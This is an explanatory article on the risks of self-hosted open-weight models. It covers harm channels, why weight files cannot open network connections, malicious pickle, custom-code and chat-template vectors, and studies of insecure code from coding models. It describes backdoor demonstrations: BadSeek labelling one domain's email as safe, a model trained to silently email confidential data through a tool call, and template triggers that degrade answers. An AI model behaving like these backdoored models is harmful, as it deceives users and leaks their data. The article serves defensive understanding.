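# How self-hosted AI models could harm their users without a network connection

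## What does it mean to run a model offline, and how could its output do harm?

A self-hosted AI model is a language model that a person or organisation runs on hardware they control, instead of sending requests to a company's servers. Self-hosting is possible because many developers publish their models' weights, the stored numbers that determine how a trained model turns input into output. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model, though its training data usually stays private. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that users can run such a model on their own computers, study it and modify it. They can also share modified copies, so the weights on a given machine may not be the ones the original developer released.

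Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest open-weight family, had passed 700 million downloads when War on the Rocks published *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026). This figure doesn't measure the number of users, because automated systems download the same file repeatedly, but self-hosting is clearly common.

Many organisations self-host to keep their prompts and documents off someone else's server. *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) summarises the usual reasoning as "we run it locally, or on US inference, so we're fine." This is right in that weights cannot open a network connection, so they cannot send anyone's documents to the model's maker, but it leaves out the model's output, which people and programs go on to use.

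The blog post *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* identifies three sources of danger in using an untrusted model: the server that hosts it, the code and file format that come with the download, and the weights. Running the model on one's own machines removes the danger from the server, and trustworthy software and a safe file format address the danger from the download, but the weights still shape every answer.

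### From a file of numbers to a page of text

Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing models, documents a widely used format for weights files in *Crate safetensors*. Each file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each tensor (a table of numbers, sometimes with more than two dimensions) by name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file is the numbers. The format has no executable content, and according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, loading such a file cannot run arbitrary code. Some older formats lack that protection. According to *Llamas on the Web* (2026), GGUF, the format common on home computers, also holds tensors and descriptive data, but the description of the model's architecture is in the program that reads the file.

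That program is the inference software, an ordinary program that uses the weights to compute the model's output. A popular one is llama.cpp, which also underlies the easier-to-use Ollama. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) says that llama.cpp loads the weights, manages memory, does the arithmetic for each piece of output, and offers a command line and a server interface for local use. It can also work with quantized weights, which are rounded to fewer bits each. At 4 bits, seven billion weights take up about 3.5 gigabytes before overheads, which an ordinary computer's memory can hold.

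The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. Write x₁, …, xₜ for the tokens so far and θ for the weights. One pass through the arithmetic gives

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ ; θ),

a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks a token on the basis of those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the arithmetic again on the longer sequence. It can process the whole prompt in parallel, but after that it usually produces the answer one token per pass. Generation stops when the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a set length, as Hugging Face's *Text generation* describes.

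The weights do not change while the model runs, so it holds no record today of a question it answered yesterday unless another program saved the text and puts it back into the prompt. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) formally defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output, and states that a single call to it, taken alone, performs no external action.

### What has to happen before text does damage

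Suppose a developer at a small firm runs a coding model on a laptop with no network connection and asks for a web page where staff can look up a customer's orders by name. The model outputs a few hundred tokens, which contain three mistakes. The answer lists a software package to install first, but the package does not exist. The database query inserts whatever the visitor typed directly into the command. Near the end, a comment wrongly describes an internal page as needing no login. These mistakes have not caused any harm yet, and they won't if the developer deletes the answer.

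In each of these cases, a person or a program outside the model has to act on the text before it does harm. The query becomes dangerous when the developer copies the page to the firm's server and somebody types a piece of database code where a name should go. The package name can do harm once a package manager, the program that fetches and installs software by name, looks it up in a public registry. The remark about logins does harm if the developer believes it.

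Many developers now leave that step to a harness, the program around a model that carries out the actions the model's output requests. The request itself is a tool call: text, in an agreed structure, that names an operation and supplies the details. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the cycle for its own models:

1. The application sends the user's message together with a list of available tools.
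2. The model's output names a tool, such as a command line, and gives the arguments, such as an installation command.
3. The application runs the operation.
4. The application adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the output contains no further tool call.

Anthropic writes that "the model never runs anything on its own," and AWS describes the models on its Bedrock service the same way. Both companies are writing about hosted models, and both can run some tools on their own servers. On a self-hosted system, the user's harness runs the tools.

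*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires a harness to have four elements: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; a way to manage what enters the model's context; and controls such as limits and checks. A bare chat window has no tool interface. If a model produces a tool call there, the user may see it as structured text, but no program acts on it.

A route by which a model's output leads to damage is a harm channel. Four of them matter for self-hosted models.

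| Harm channel | What the output contains | Who or what acts on it | How damage follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | A program with an exploitable weakness | A developer, then the machine that runs the program | An attacker uses the weakness, perhaps months later |
| Package names | The name of a missing or malicious package | A package manager, on a developer's or a harness's command | The installed package runs an attacker's code |
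| Slanted advice | A recommendation or verdict that favours some interest | A reader, or a program that acts on the verdict | A bad decision that nobody traces to the model |
| Tool calls | A request to run a command, change a file or send a message | The harness | Damaged files, or data that leaves the machine |

Slanted advice can also do harm when it goes to another program instead of a person. Companies use language models to screen posts and flag fraud, and other software then acts on the model's verdict. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), points to the same hazard in applications that build a command from a model's output and execute it "without any human supervision".

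### Four deployments

Which channels are open depends on whether the owner's setup includes a harness and whether it has an outbound connection, meaning any path by which data can leave the machine or network where the model runs. Below, "agent" means a model together with its harness.

1. Isolated chat. A person puts questions to a model on a machine with no outbound connection and reads the answers. Nothing happens unless the reader acts.
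2. Isolated coding assistant. The model again runs without an outbound connection, but its code later runs elsewhere, for instance on a company server or on a build machine that downloads packages. The isolation protects the model's machine and does nothing for the machines that run the code.
3. Local agent. A harness can read and change files and run commands, and nothing on the machine can reach the outside. A bad tool call can wipe a folder within seconds. Data stays put until somebody carries it out.
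4. Connected agent. The harness has tools and at least one outbound connection, such as web search, email or access to a code-hosting site.

An agent that is allowed to run commands on a networked laptop has an outbound connection even if nobody gave it an email tool, because ordinary commands can reach the network. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) separates sandboxing, which sets the enforceable boundary around what an agent can do, from permissions, which determine what it may do inside that boundary without asking. Whether an agent is local depends only on the boundary. An agent that needs its owner's approval for each web request is still connected, though more closely supervised.

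A self-hosted model isn't necessarily offline, either. Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but changing one setting exposes it to the internet. For *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS (the research arm of a security company) and the internet-scanning firm Censys found 175,108 machines running Ollama that anyone on the internet could reach. The scans covered 293 days and found machines in 130 countries, more than 48% of which advertised tool calling. They could detect only exposed machines, so they don't show how many people run models in isolation. SentinelLABS interprets the tool-calling figure as a sign that these systems are connected to outside software, but it shows only that the machines support tool calls, not that they have a harness to execute them.

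Security specialists have tended to see the danger in the more connected setups. Albergotti (2025), in *DeepSeek's hidden security risks foreshadow AI's future*, interviewed Alex Stamos, then chief information security officer at SentinelOne, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight R1 model. "Right now all this thing can do is export output text," Stamos said, and he expected the risk to grow once people gave such models control over computers. His description fits isolated chat well, but it understates the risk from an isolated coding assistant, whose output text is a program that somebody intends to run.

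### Three causes of harm

The invented package in the developer's answer can also show how differently the same harm may arise.

The model may have made the name up. Language models do this without anyone intending it, and usually the installation fails and the user loses a few minutes. This is an ordinary defect, with no attacker involved. Some ordinary defects do far more harm, as when an agent deletes the wrong folder.

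If a stranger notices models inventing that name and registers a package under it, a developer who follows the model's answer will install the stranger's code. The stranger has exploited the model's defect without changing its weights. Prompt injection also lets a third party exploit a defect in the model. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that reads it may carry them out because the model receives data and instructions through a single channel.

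In the remaining case, someone has deliberately taught the model to recommend a package that they control. This planted behaviour could come from the original developer, from someone who modified a copy of the weights and uploaded it again, or from an outsider who slipped material into the training data without the developer's knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues use "data poisoning" for interference through the training data and "model poisoning" for interference through control of the model itself.

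The developer sees the same line of text whatever the cause, but the causes need separate treatment because the evidence for each is different. Researchers can measure an ordinary defect by running a model on thousands of prompts and counting failures, but a high rate of insecure code is not a sign of sabotage. Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary flaws such as inaccuracy out of their taxonomy because the research field they describe studies attacks. To show exploitation by a third party outside the laboratory, somebody has to find the attacker's package or page. A laboratory can prove that planted behaviour is possible by building it, but this does not show that anyone has tried it on real users.

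A planted behaviour may always be active, as with a constant bias in a model's recommendations. If it appears only when the input meets a chosen condition, it is a backdoor. That condition is the trigger, and what the model does in response is the payload.

*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* introduces BadSeek, an open coding model from the Qwen family with one layer altered. When BadSeek sorted email, it labelled every message from one internet domain as safe, even if the message was malicious. The sender's domain is the trigger, and the false label is the payload. A mail program that trusted the label would deliver the message. The alteration took fewer than 100 training examples and half an hour on one graphics card. The post gives examples of the backdoor working but no measured success rate. An attacker would only have to send an email, and would not need command and control, the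 connection through which an attacker instructs planted software and receives its reports.

Vassilev and colleagues note that a good trigger is rare in normal use, because a payload that fired often would be noticed. A trigger that is rare for most people can still occur daily for the target. Kaplan, whose company sells software that watches for this kind of behaviour, used about 200 invented examples to train a very small model to respond to confidential drug-research data with a tool call that would email the data to an outside address, followed by a helpful answer that didn't mention the email. The demonstration used a dummy email tool, so no data was sent. A connected agent with a real email tool would have sent it. In an isolated chat, the same weights would produce the same request, but no program would carry it out.

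## Can downloaded weights phone home?

In July 2025 the security team of Masaryk University, in the Czech Republic, advised staff and students against using DeepSeek's products. The team's *Warning* (2025) acknowledged that the national cyber agency had exempted DeepSeek's open models when people run them only locally, but added that, unless something blocks it, "even a local model can send HTTP requests" (the messages browsers and apps use to communicate with servers).

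The strongest version of the worry about downloaded weights is that DeepSeek might have built its weights to copy a firm's records to China. Chinese law obliges the company to support the state's intelligence work and to keep quiet about it, and its phone app already sends what people type to servers in China. The weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way an engineer reads a program, so a firm that loads them beside its contracts and customer records is trusting a file it can't inspect.

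The firm can rule this out by looking at what a computer does with the weights, though not by reading the weights themselves.

### Why numbers cannot open a connection

To send data over a network, a program has to ask the operating system to connect to an address and then pass it the data. Making that request takes executable code, but a safetensors file, as Hugging Face specifies it, contains only a descriptive header and numbers, which the inference software copies into memory.

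The software then does arithmetic with the numbers from the weights file. A typical step is y = Wx, where x is a list of numbers that represents the text so far and W is a table from the file. With different values in W, DeepSeek would compute a different y and eventually produce different words. In some designs, the values also affect which table the software uses next. But every step is arithmetic, and no choice of values can turn a multiplication into a request for a network connection. The model can output a program that uploads files, but a person or another program has to run it.

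Kimchi, a company that sells hosting for open-weight models, writes in *A model weight file can't call home! The case for Open-weight models* (2026), "A matrix of numbers has no networking capability." Kimchi profits if customers believe this, but the statement is correct. Kimchi adds that network traffic comes from the software around the model.

The argument assumes that the software only reads the file as data. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned an outside audit of the safetensors library to check this. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain et al., 2023) found no high-severity flaws and three of medium severity. One was that the library accepted files with extra data appended, so two programs might read the same file as two different models. The appended data doesn't run by itself. The auditors also found that a tool for converting PyTorch files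 to safetensors could run an attacker's code, a danger that comes from the older format the tool has to open. The audit is reassuring, but two consultants did it in a week on one version of the library, so it doesn't guarantee that later versions are safe.

### What DeepSeek's own services send

The data flows behind the fear are real, but they come from DeepSeek's hosted services. The Czech cyber security agency, NÚKIB, concluded in its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) that the mobile app "almost certainly" collects everything a user gives the chatbot, along with details of the device, and stores it on servers in China. The iPhone version sends some of the device data unencrypted. The agency also cited information that the data reaches servers of Huawei and China Mobile. Earlier that year, Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's web login page contained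 disguised code with links to China Mobile's infrastructure. According to the security researchers who deciphered it, the code could send some login information there.

DeepSeek discloses in its policy that its servers "are located in the People's Republic of China," according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The current version of the policy (DeepSeek, 2026) applies to the company's apps, websites, software and related services.

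DeepSeek's API (application programming interface) can send the same kind of data less visibly. It lets another company's program pass text to DeepSeek's servers and receive the answer. NÚKIB points out that people who use such a program may not know that DeepSeek is involved.

If the firm runs a copy of the R1 weights on its own server, an employee's question goes to that server, where the inference software computes an answer and sends it back. DeepSeek's machines are not involved. In January 2025, days after R1's launch, security analysts found an unprotected DeepSeek database with more than a million log lines, including chat histories and secret keys. People who ran the weights on their own hardware had no records in it, Kimchi observes, because their questions never went to DeepSeek.

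### Code that arrives with the weights

A model download often contains more than weights, and some of the additions can open connections. The best-known case is pickle, Python's general method for saving objects to a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions that a simple virtual machine follows to rebuild the saved object. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that these instructions can import a function and call it with arguments that the file supplies. An attacker who writes the file can therefore make the computer run a command as soon as somebody loads the model.

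Model files in public circulation have phoned home, but the code packed with the weights made the connection, not the weights themselves. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on malicious pickle models. Some of these models opened a reverse shell, a connection that gives an attacker a command line on the victim's machine, and some stole credentials.

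Qin and colleagues found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so the format alone doesn't indicate bad intent. Of the 8,859 of these files with a scan result, Hugging Face's scanner had labelled 21 unsafe. Even that label is weak evidence of an attack, because PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in the same study.

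Monthly downloads from repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over two years, according to figures up to March 2025 in *PickleFuzzer* (2026), but these counts may overstate the exposure. *PickleBall* (2025) attributes 1.70 billion monthly downloads to repositories that hold both a pickle and a safetensors copy, and a download from one of those doesn't show which copy the user loaded. Where both exist, the user can choose the safetensors copy. Loaders that permit only approved functions offer another defence, though PickleBall's loader failed to open 51 of 252 harmless models.

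Some repositories also include ordinary Python code. When a research group invents a new model design, the easiest way to specify how the weights fit together is to include a program that does it. Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for loading models, runs such code if the user sets an option called `trust_remote_code`. The code then has the same access to the computer and network as any other Python program the user starts. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). They give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose repository contains a Python configuration file that describes the model. That file isn't malicious, but a stranger who uploads a modified copy of R1 could replace it with a malicious one.

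Users can switch off the option to run custom code, but until recently this did not always stop the code from running. vLLM is an inference program that many organisations use on servers. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how vLLM ran a repository's code during loading even with the option switched off. After the developers fixed this, the files for two model types still contained another flaw. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* traces it to a line that set the option to "true" whatever the user had chosen. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* names the affected models as NemotronVL and KimiK25.

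### Bugs and usage reports in the inference software

A format that contains only data still needs a program, called a parser, to work out where each piece begins and ends. If the parser has a bug, a file with false sizes or positions can make it write to the wrong part of memory, which attackers can sometimes exploit to run their own code. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, describes such a bug in llama.cpp. The program could reserve too little memory for a GGUF file and then write at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of it. The developers had fixed a similar bug in the same source file but missed some areas. Two months later, Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026) listed several more flaws in the GGUF parsers.

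Ollama had a flaw that leaked data instead. According to *Bleeding Llama*, the flaw could make the server read memory beyond the proper limits, and about 300,000 servers exposed to the internet were potentially vulnerable before version 0.17.1 fixed it. These flaws are programming mistakes that a crafted file could exploit, and updating the software removes the known ones.

The inference software may also connect by design. vLLM reports usage data to its developers by default. The example in its *Usage Stats Collection* lists the processor, graphics card, amount of memory, model architecture and various settings, but no prompts or answers. According to its source code, vLLM sends a follow-up report every ten minutes. Another inference server, Text Generation Inference, sends a signal every fifteen minutes if it runs inside a Docker container (a packaged environment for software), according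 to Hugging Face's *Collection of Usage Statistics*. Somebody who runs DeepSeek's weights on vLLM and watches the network will therefore see regular outgoing messages and could easily blame the model. But vLLM sends these reports whichever company's weights it runs, and users can turn them off.

### A chat template can change the answers

Along with the weights, a GGUF file also contains a chat template, a small program that formats the input each time the model answers. A conversational model expects this input in a fixed layout, with markers that separate the user's words from standing instructions.

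Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, showed that a changed template is enough for a backdoor. They describe a model file as a pair (θ, T), where θ is the weights and T is the template. The attacker replaces T with an altered template T′ and leaves θ alone. For a conversation m,

T′(m) = hidden instructions followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase;

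T′(m) = T(m), otherwise.

The researchers tested eighteen models from seven families. With the trigger present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%, and in a separate test the models inserted links chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. They measured no loss of quality when the trigger was absent. Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag the altered files. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the template inserts an instruction before the user's message or the standing instructions.

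Both works are laboratory demonstrations, but real attackers clearly have an opportunity. Developers such as DeepSeek usually publish full-precision weights, and volunteers make most of the smaller GGUF copies that people run at home. By April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files containing 3,130 distinct templates. Checking that every weight matches the original would miss this attack, but comparing the template with the developer's version would reveal it.

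An altered template normally affects only text and can't open a connection. However, a 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library for using llama.cpp from Python, let a template run arbitrary code. Running templates in a restricted environment solves that problem, but it doesn't stop them from adding hidden instructions, because templates are meant to add text to the prompt.

### Official measures on the app and the weights

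NÚKIB, the Czech cyber agency, rates the threat from DeepSeek's apps, websites and APIs as high in a warning that covers devices with access to the country's critical and other important information systems. The warning exempts DeepSeek's open-source language models, "the entire source code of which is publicly available and analysable", provided that they run locally and cannot communicate with the company's servers. The description of the source code fits weights poorly, since no one can analyse billions of numbers as source code. Whether a model can communicate with the servers depends on how it is installed. NÚKIB also complains in the same document that DeepSeek's products distort information in favour of Chinese political narratives, so the exemption isn't a judgement that the models' answers are sound. After the warning, the Czech government banned the company's products from employees'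 devices, according to The Record's *DeepSeek a threat to national security, warns Czech cyber agency*.

Masaryk University added that a local model can send requests. This is true of an installation, which can send data through custom code, usage reports or tools that the owner has connected to the model, but it is not true of the weights themselves. The university suggested using Microsoft Copilot instead, which is a hosted service, so prompts leave the user's machine under a contract with Microsoft.

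Many other measures concern access to the service. According to a State of Tennessee timeline, the state blocked DeepSeek from government devices and networks on January 30, 2025, and Taiwan, Australia, South Korea and several American states and agencies banned it from government devices soon after. Blocking DeepSeek's servers stops the app but doesn't affect weights already downloaded from Hugging Face. Some instructions are vague enough that they could also cover a local copy. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* reports, for example, that NASA and the US Navy told employees not to use DeepSeek. Kimchi's post therefore doesn't give enough support for its claim that no country has restricted the weights.

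Senator Josh Hawley ignored the distinction. Albergotti reported that he called for legislation that could imprison Americans for using open-source Chinese models. His stated reasons included the "gig of data that flows into Chinese AI", but a local copy of the weights sends no data to China. A ban on local use would need a different justification, such as a wish to deny Chinese companies influence or distrust of their models' output.

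### A network test and its limits

An owner who doesn't want to rely on the argument from file formats can watch the network:

1. Download the model's files beforehand, so that ordinary downloads don't confuse the result, and note the version of every program involved.
2. Record outbound connections at the router or a separate firewall. Malicious code on the machine itself might hide from a monitor that runs there.
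3. Check that the monitor works. With vLLM, leave usage reporting on, confirm that the reports show up, and then turn it off.
4. Load the model and use it normally for several hours, with invented documents that resemble the real ones.
5. Trace each connection to the program that made it. System updates and other software will explain many of them.

A test that lasts only a few minutes could miss a report sent every ten or fifteen minutes. Encryption will usually hide a message's content, but a network monitor can still record its destination address and size.

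If the test shows no unexplained connections, the owner knows that this software made none while running with these files and settings. Custom code could still be waiting for a set date, and the next update to the inference software might make it start sending a new report. The file format gives a stronger assurance about the weights alone than any test, because it doesn't depend on which prompts the owner tried.

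Neither the format nor the test rules out harmful output. In the earlier example of the developer's laptop, a network monitor would have recorded nothing while the model wrote the insecure database query.

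## How often do coding models write insecure code when nobody intends it?

The insecure database query in the earlier example was an ordinary defect. Researchers measure how often models produce such defects by asking them for many programs and attacking each one. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) did this with 32 models from two proprietary families (OpenAI's and Google's) and five open-weight families (Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax). Among the newest flagship models, 13% to 28% of all answers did what the task asked but were vulnerable to the attack. Every family still produces such code, and the open-weight families did not do systematically worse than the proprietary ones.

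### How the researchers tested 380,800 programs

The tasks come from CWEval, a set of 119 short programming exercises in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. They cover 31 entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the numbered catalogue of software weakness types kept by the non-profit MITRE. In each exercise, the model receives part of a source file, with a function's name and inputs, a comment on what the function should do, and the libraries it may use. It then has to write the function. The comment doesn't mention security, which reflects how people ordinarily ask for code.

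Each answer then goes through a functional test, which checks that the program does its job, and a security test, which runs it on an input crafted to trigger the weakness. In log injection (CWE-117), for example, an attacker sends a message containing a line break followed by text that looks like a genuine log entry. A program that copies the message into its log unchanged still does its job, but it lets the attacker forge entries.

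With 100 answers per task from every model, the total is 119 × 100 × 32 = 380,800 programs. Let n be the 100 answers to task i, pᵢ the number that work, and bᵢ the number that work and also withstand the attack. The study uses four measures:

- func@1 is the average of pᵢ/n over all tasks, or the chance that a single answer works.
- func-sec@1 is the average of bᵢ/n, or the chance that a single answer works and is secure.
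- The functionality-security gap is func@1 − func-sec@1, the share of all answers that work but are insecure.
- The conditional vulnerability rate is (p − b)/p, where p and b are totals over a group of tasks. It gives the insecure share of the working answers.

Suppose a model answers two tasks 100 times each. All of its answers to the first task work and are secure. For the second, 80 answers work, but only 20 of those withstand the attack. Then func@1 is (1.00 + 0.80)/2 = 0.90 and func-sec@1 is (1.00 + 0.20)/2 = 0.60, so the gap is 0.30. Of the 180 working answers, 60 are insecure, so the conditional vulnerability rate is 33%.

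The study also asks what happens if the model gets k attempts at each task and only one has to succeed:

func@k = the average over tasks of 1 − C(n − pᵢ, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, so the fraction is the probability that all k chosen answers fail. For func-sec@k, bᵢ replaces pᵢ. In the example, the second task has 20 secure answers, so fifty attempts would almost certainly include at least one, and the gap would practically disappear. This would show that the model can write the secure version, but it wouldn't help a developer who takes the first answer and has no attack test to pick out a good one.

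### Results by family

On a single attempt, the newest flagship models' gaps ranged from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the change in each family's gap since the first version tested, in percentage points. A negative number means the gap has narrowed.

| Family | Newest flagship tested | Change, one attempt | Change, fifty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.5 | −14.8 |
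| DeepSeek (open) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | −9.4 | −16.0 |
| MiniMax (open) | MiniMax M3 | −5.6 | −8.5 |
| Qwen (open) | Qwen 3.5 | −5.0 | No significant change |
| Z.ai (open) | GLM 5.2 | −4.6 | −7.7 |
| Moonshot (open) | Kimi K2.7 Code | −3.7 | No significant change |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No significant change | −10.7 |

These changes don't rank the families by speed, because the periods differ. OpenAI's first model dates from May 2024 and MiniMax's from December 2025.

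A newer model can also be safer to use even if the gap barely changes. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of answers that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that worked and were secure rose by about as much, from roughly 38% to 66%. The gap between these shares therefore barely changed, but the share of working answers that were insecure fell from about 44% to 30%.

Progress wasn't steady, either. GPT-5 had a slightly smaller gap than its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At fifty attempts, the gaps for Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot widened in the middle version and then narrowed. Qwen's middle version, Qwen 3 Coder, was built specifically for programming, but it was clearly the family's least secure flagship on six of the 16 worst weakness types. So a model can become less secure from one release to the next without anyone tampering with it.

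Some of the improvement may also come from models having trained on CWEval's exercises, which were public before most of these models came out.

### Small models

People who run a model on a laptop usually need a small one. At 4 bits per weight, the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.5 takes up about 13.5 gigabytes before overheads, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, would need about 800 gigabytes. Santos de Moura and colleagues made 22 comparisons between flagship models and their compact counterparts, counting results with one attempt and with fifty attempts separately. They found no significant difference in 13 comparisons, and in eight of the other nine the compact model had the wider gap.

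When given a single attempt, the two sizes of Qwen didn't differ significantly in any version, which is encouraging for people who run the smaller one on a laptop. But DeepSeek V4 Flash had a gap 5.9 points wider than V4 Pro's, even though it wrote working code almost as often. A developer who checked only whether the code ran would not notice the difference.

The researchers ran the open-weight models in the compressed form their developers publish, mostly at 8 bits per weight. Many people at home use copies that volunteers have compressed further. The study cites earlier research as evidence that official compression does little harm, but that research measured whether code works, not whether it is secure.

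### Which weaknesses persist

The average gap combines weaknesses that models now handle well with others they almost always get wrong. Log injection and HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), in which a line break lets an attacker add to a web server's reply, still appeared in close to 100% of working answers from nearly every model. OpenAI was the exception on response splitting, which GPT-5 avoided in more than half of its working answers.

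Results for other weaknesses varied by model family. In cross-site scripting (CWE-79), a page displays one visitor's text so that another visitor's browser runs it as code. OpenAI's newest flagship never had this flaw, and the rate fell sharply for DeepSeek and MiniMax but stayed at the maximum for Qwen. Path traversal (CWE-22) lets an attacker use a crafted file name to reach files outside the intended folder. At least half of the working answers from each family's newest model had this flaw, except for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Only one weakness, a failure to check digital signatures properly (CWE-347), separated the proprietary families from the open-weight ones.

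The vulnerability rate also depends on the programming language. C had the highest conditional vulnerability rate for 27 of the 32 models. The signature flaw appeared in 73% of working answers in Go but only 4% in Python, largely because the languages' libraries differ.

Several weakness types have only one or two exercises each, so the rates by type are less reliable than the averages. But the averages count a forged log entry the same as an attack that reads private files.

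### An earlier study with a gloomier title

*Smarter, but Not Safer*, by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, tested four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Meta's open-weight Llama on the same exercises, collecting ten answers per task from each model, or 14,280 programs in total. With ten attempts at each task, the gap was 10 points for the newest GPT, 17.7 for the newest Claude Sonnet and 25.2 for the newest Llama. The gap had narrowed significantly since the first version for GPT and Claude but not for Llama, so the researchers concluded that open-weight models were stagnating.

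A single model family provides little support for that conclusion. The newest Llama model in the study, Llama 4 Scout, dates from early 2025, and its single-attempt gap of 29.6 points is close to that of the proprietary Gemini 3.1 Pro. All five open-weight families in the later study narrowed their gaps significantly on at least one of the two measures, so Llama's record is very weak evidence about Qwen or DeepSeek models.

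The title is also harsher than the study's figures for proprietary models. Cannavale and colleagues call the improvement marginal. That fits the step from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o, where the gap narrowed by 4.7 points, but by GPT-5.2 it had narrowed by about 22 points. Both studies found that log injection and response splitting remain unsolved, and that the newest proprietary models have become worse at avoiding one memory error, the out-of-bounds read (CWE-125). Early GPT and Claude models avoided it in this test, but every working answer from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 contained it.

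### Why published rates differ so much

The best-known figure comes from Pearce and colleagues, who found in 2021 that about 40% of the programs written by GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, were vulnerable. Figures for current models still range from about 10% to more than 70%.

Results for a single model can vary widely between tests. About 66% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers in CWEval worked and were secure. In Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), the same model passed 52% of the security checks. Ilya Kabanov tested it and three other models in a study reported by SecurityBrief UK. Between 83% and 95% of the four models' answers worked, but only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to expose. Checkmarx, which sells security software, paid for the study and said it had no influence on the tests or conclusions.

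The choice of tasks explains a large part of such differences. Veracode, which also sells security software, uses 80 exercises divided equally among four weaknesses. Over all the models it has tested, the average pass rates were:

| Weakness | Share of answers that passed |
|---|---|
| Weak encryption (CWE-327) | 87% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-80) | 15% |
| Log injection (CWE-117) | 12% |

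By this measure, a model avoids SQL injection, the flaw in the developer's order-lookup page, about five times in six. The share of generated code rated secure would be 85% on a benchmark that tested only the first two weaknesses and 14% on one that tested only the last two.

Veracode emphasises that the average score has hardly changed. It was 55% in both the company's first report and its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), and 56% for the eleven models tested in summer 2026. The company calls this a ceiling, but it is partly a result of the test itself. Log injection makes up a quarter of the exercises, so a model that failed all of those and passed everything else would score 75%. GPT-5 Mini came close to that with 72% in Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025). CWEval covers a much wider range of weaknesses, and newer models handle some of them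 better, so its results show progress that doesn't appear in Veracode's average.

Veracode's results also fit those of Santos de Moura and colleagues on model size and openness. Size made little difference, with average pass rates of 53% for models above 100 billion weights and 51% for those below 20 billion. Whether a model's weights were open didn't determine its rank either. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 57%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although GPT-5.5 led with 68%.

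The measured rate of insecure code also depends on how flaws are detected. Veracode uses static analysis, in which a scanner searches the source code for insecure patterns without running it. CWEval uses dynamic tests, which run the program and attack it. Static scanners can miss many flaws. In SecurityEval, an early benchmark, the scanner CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of the samples from Copilot, while people who read the same code found it in 74%. Scanners can also flag code that nobody could exploit. A successful attack is better evidence that a flaw is real, but a dynamic test only tries the attacks its developers thought of.

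In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) ran two scanners on four Claude models' answers to 26 Python exercises. The scanners found nothing wrong in 54% of first drafts from Opus 4.8 and 31% from the smaller Haiku 4.5. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, reports that another static study of Python code, by Yan and colleagues, found vulnerable code in between 9.8% and 42.1% of cases. Tihanyi and colleagues used a stricter method, formal verification, which checks mathematically how a program can behave. They found at least 62% of 331,000 generated C programs vulnerable. C programs have more ways to fail such a check than Python programs because C leaves memory management to the programmer.

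Some vulnerability counts depend almost entirely on the study's procedure. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked three chatbots for nine office scripts, such as one that emails a list of recipients. They then asked another AI tool, Claude Code, to list at most five vulnerabilities in each script. It listed five for every script, 45 in total. A different limit would have produced a different total, and nobody confirmed the findings with an attack, though all nine scripts may well have been flawed.

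Even with the same tests, one set of results can be accurately reported as several different percentages. In CWEval, 28% of all Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers worked but were insecure, 30% of its working answers were insecure, and 34% of all its answers failed at least one test.

### Whole applications and coding agents

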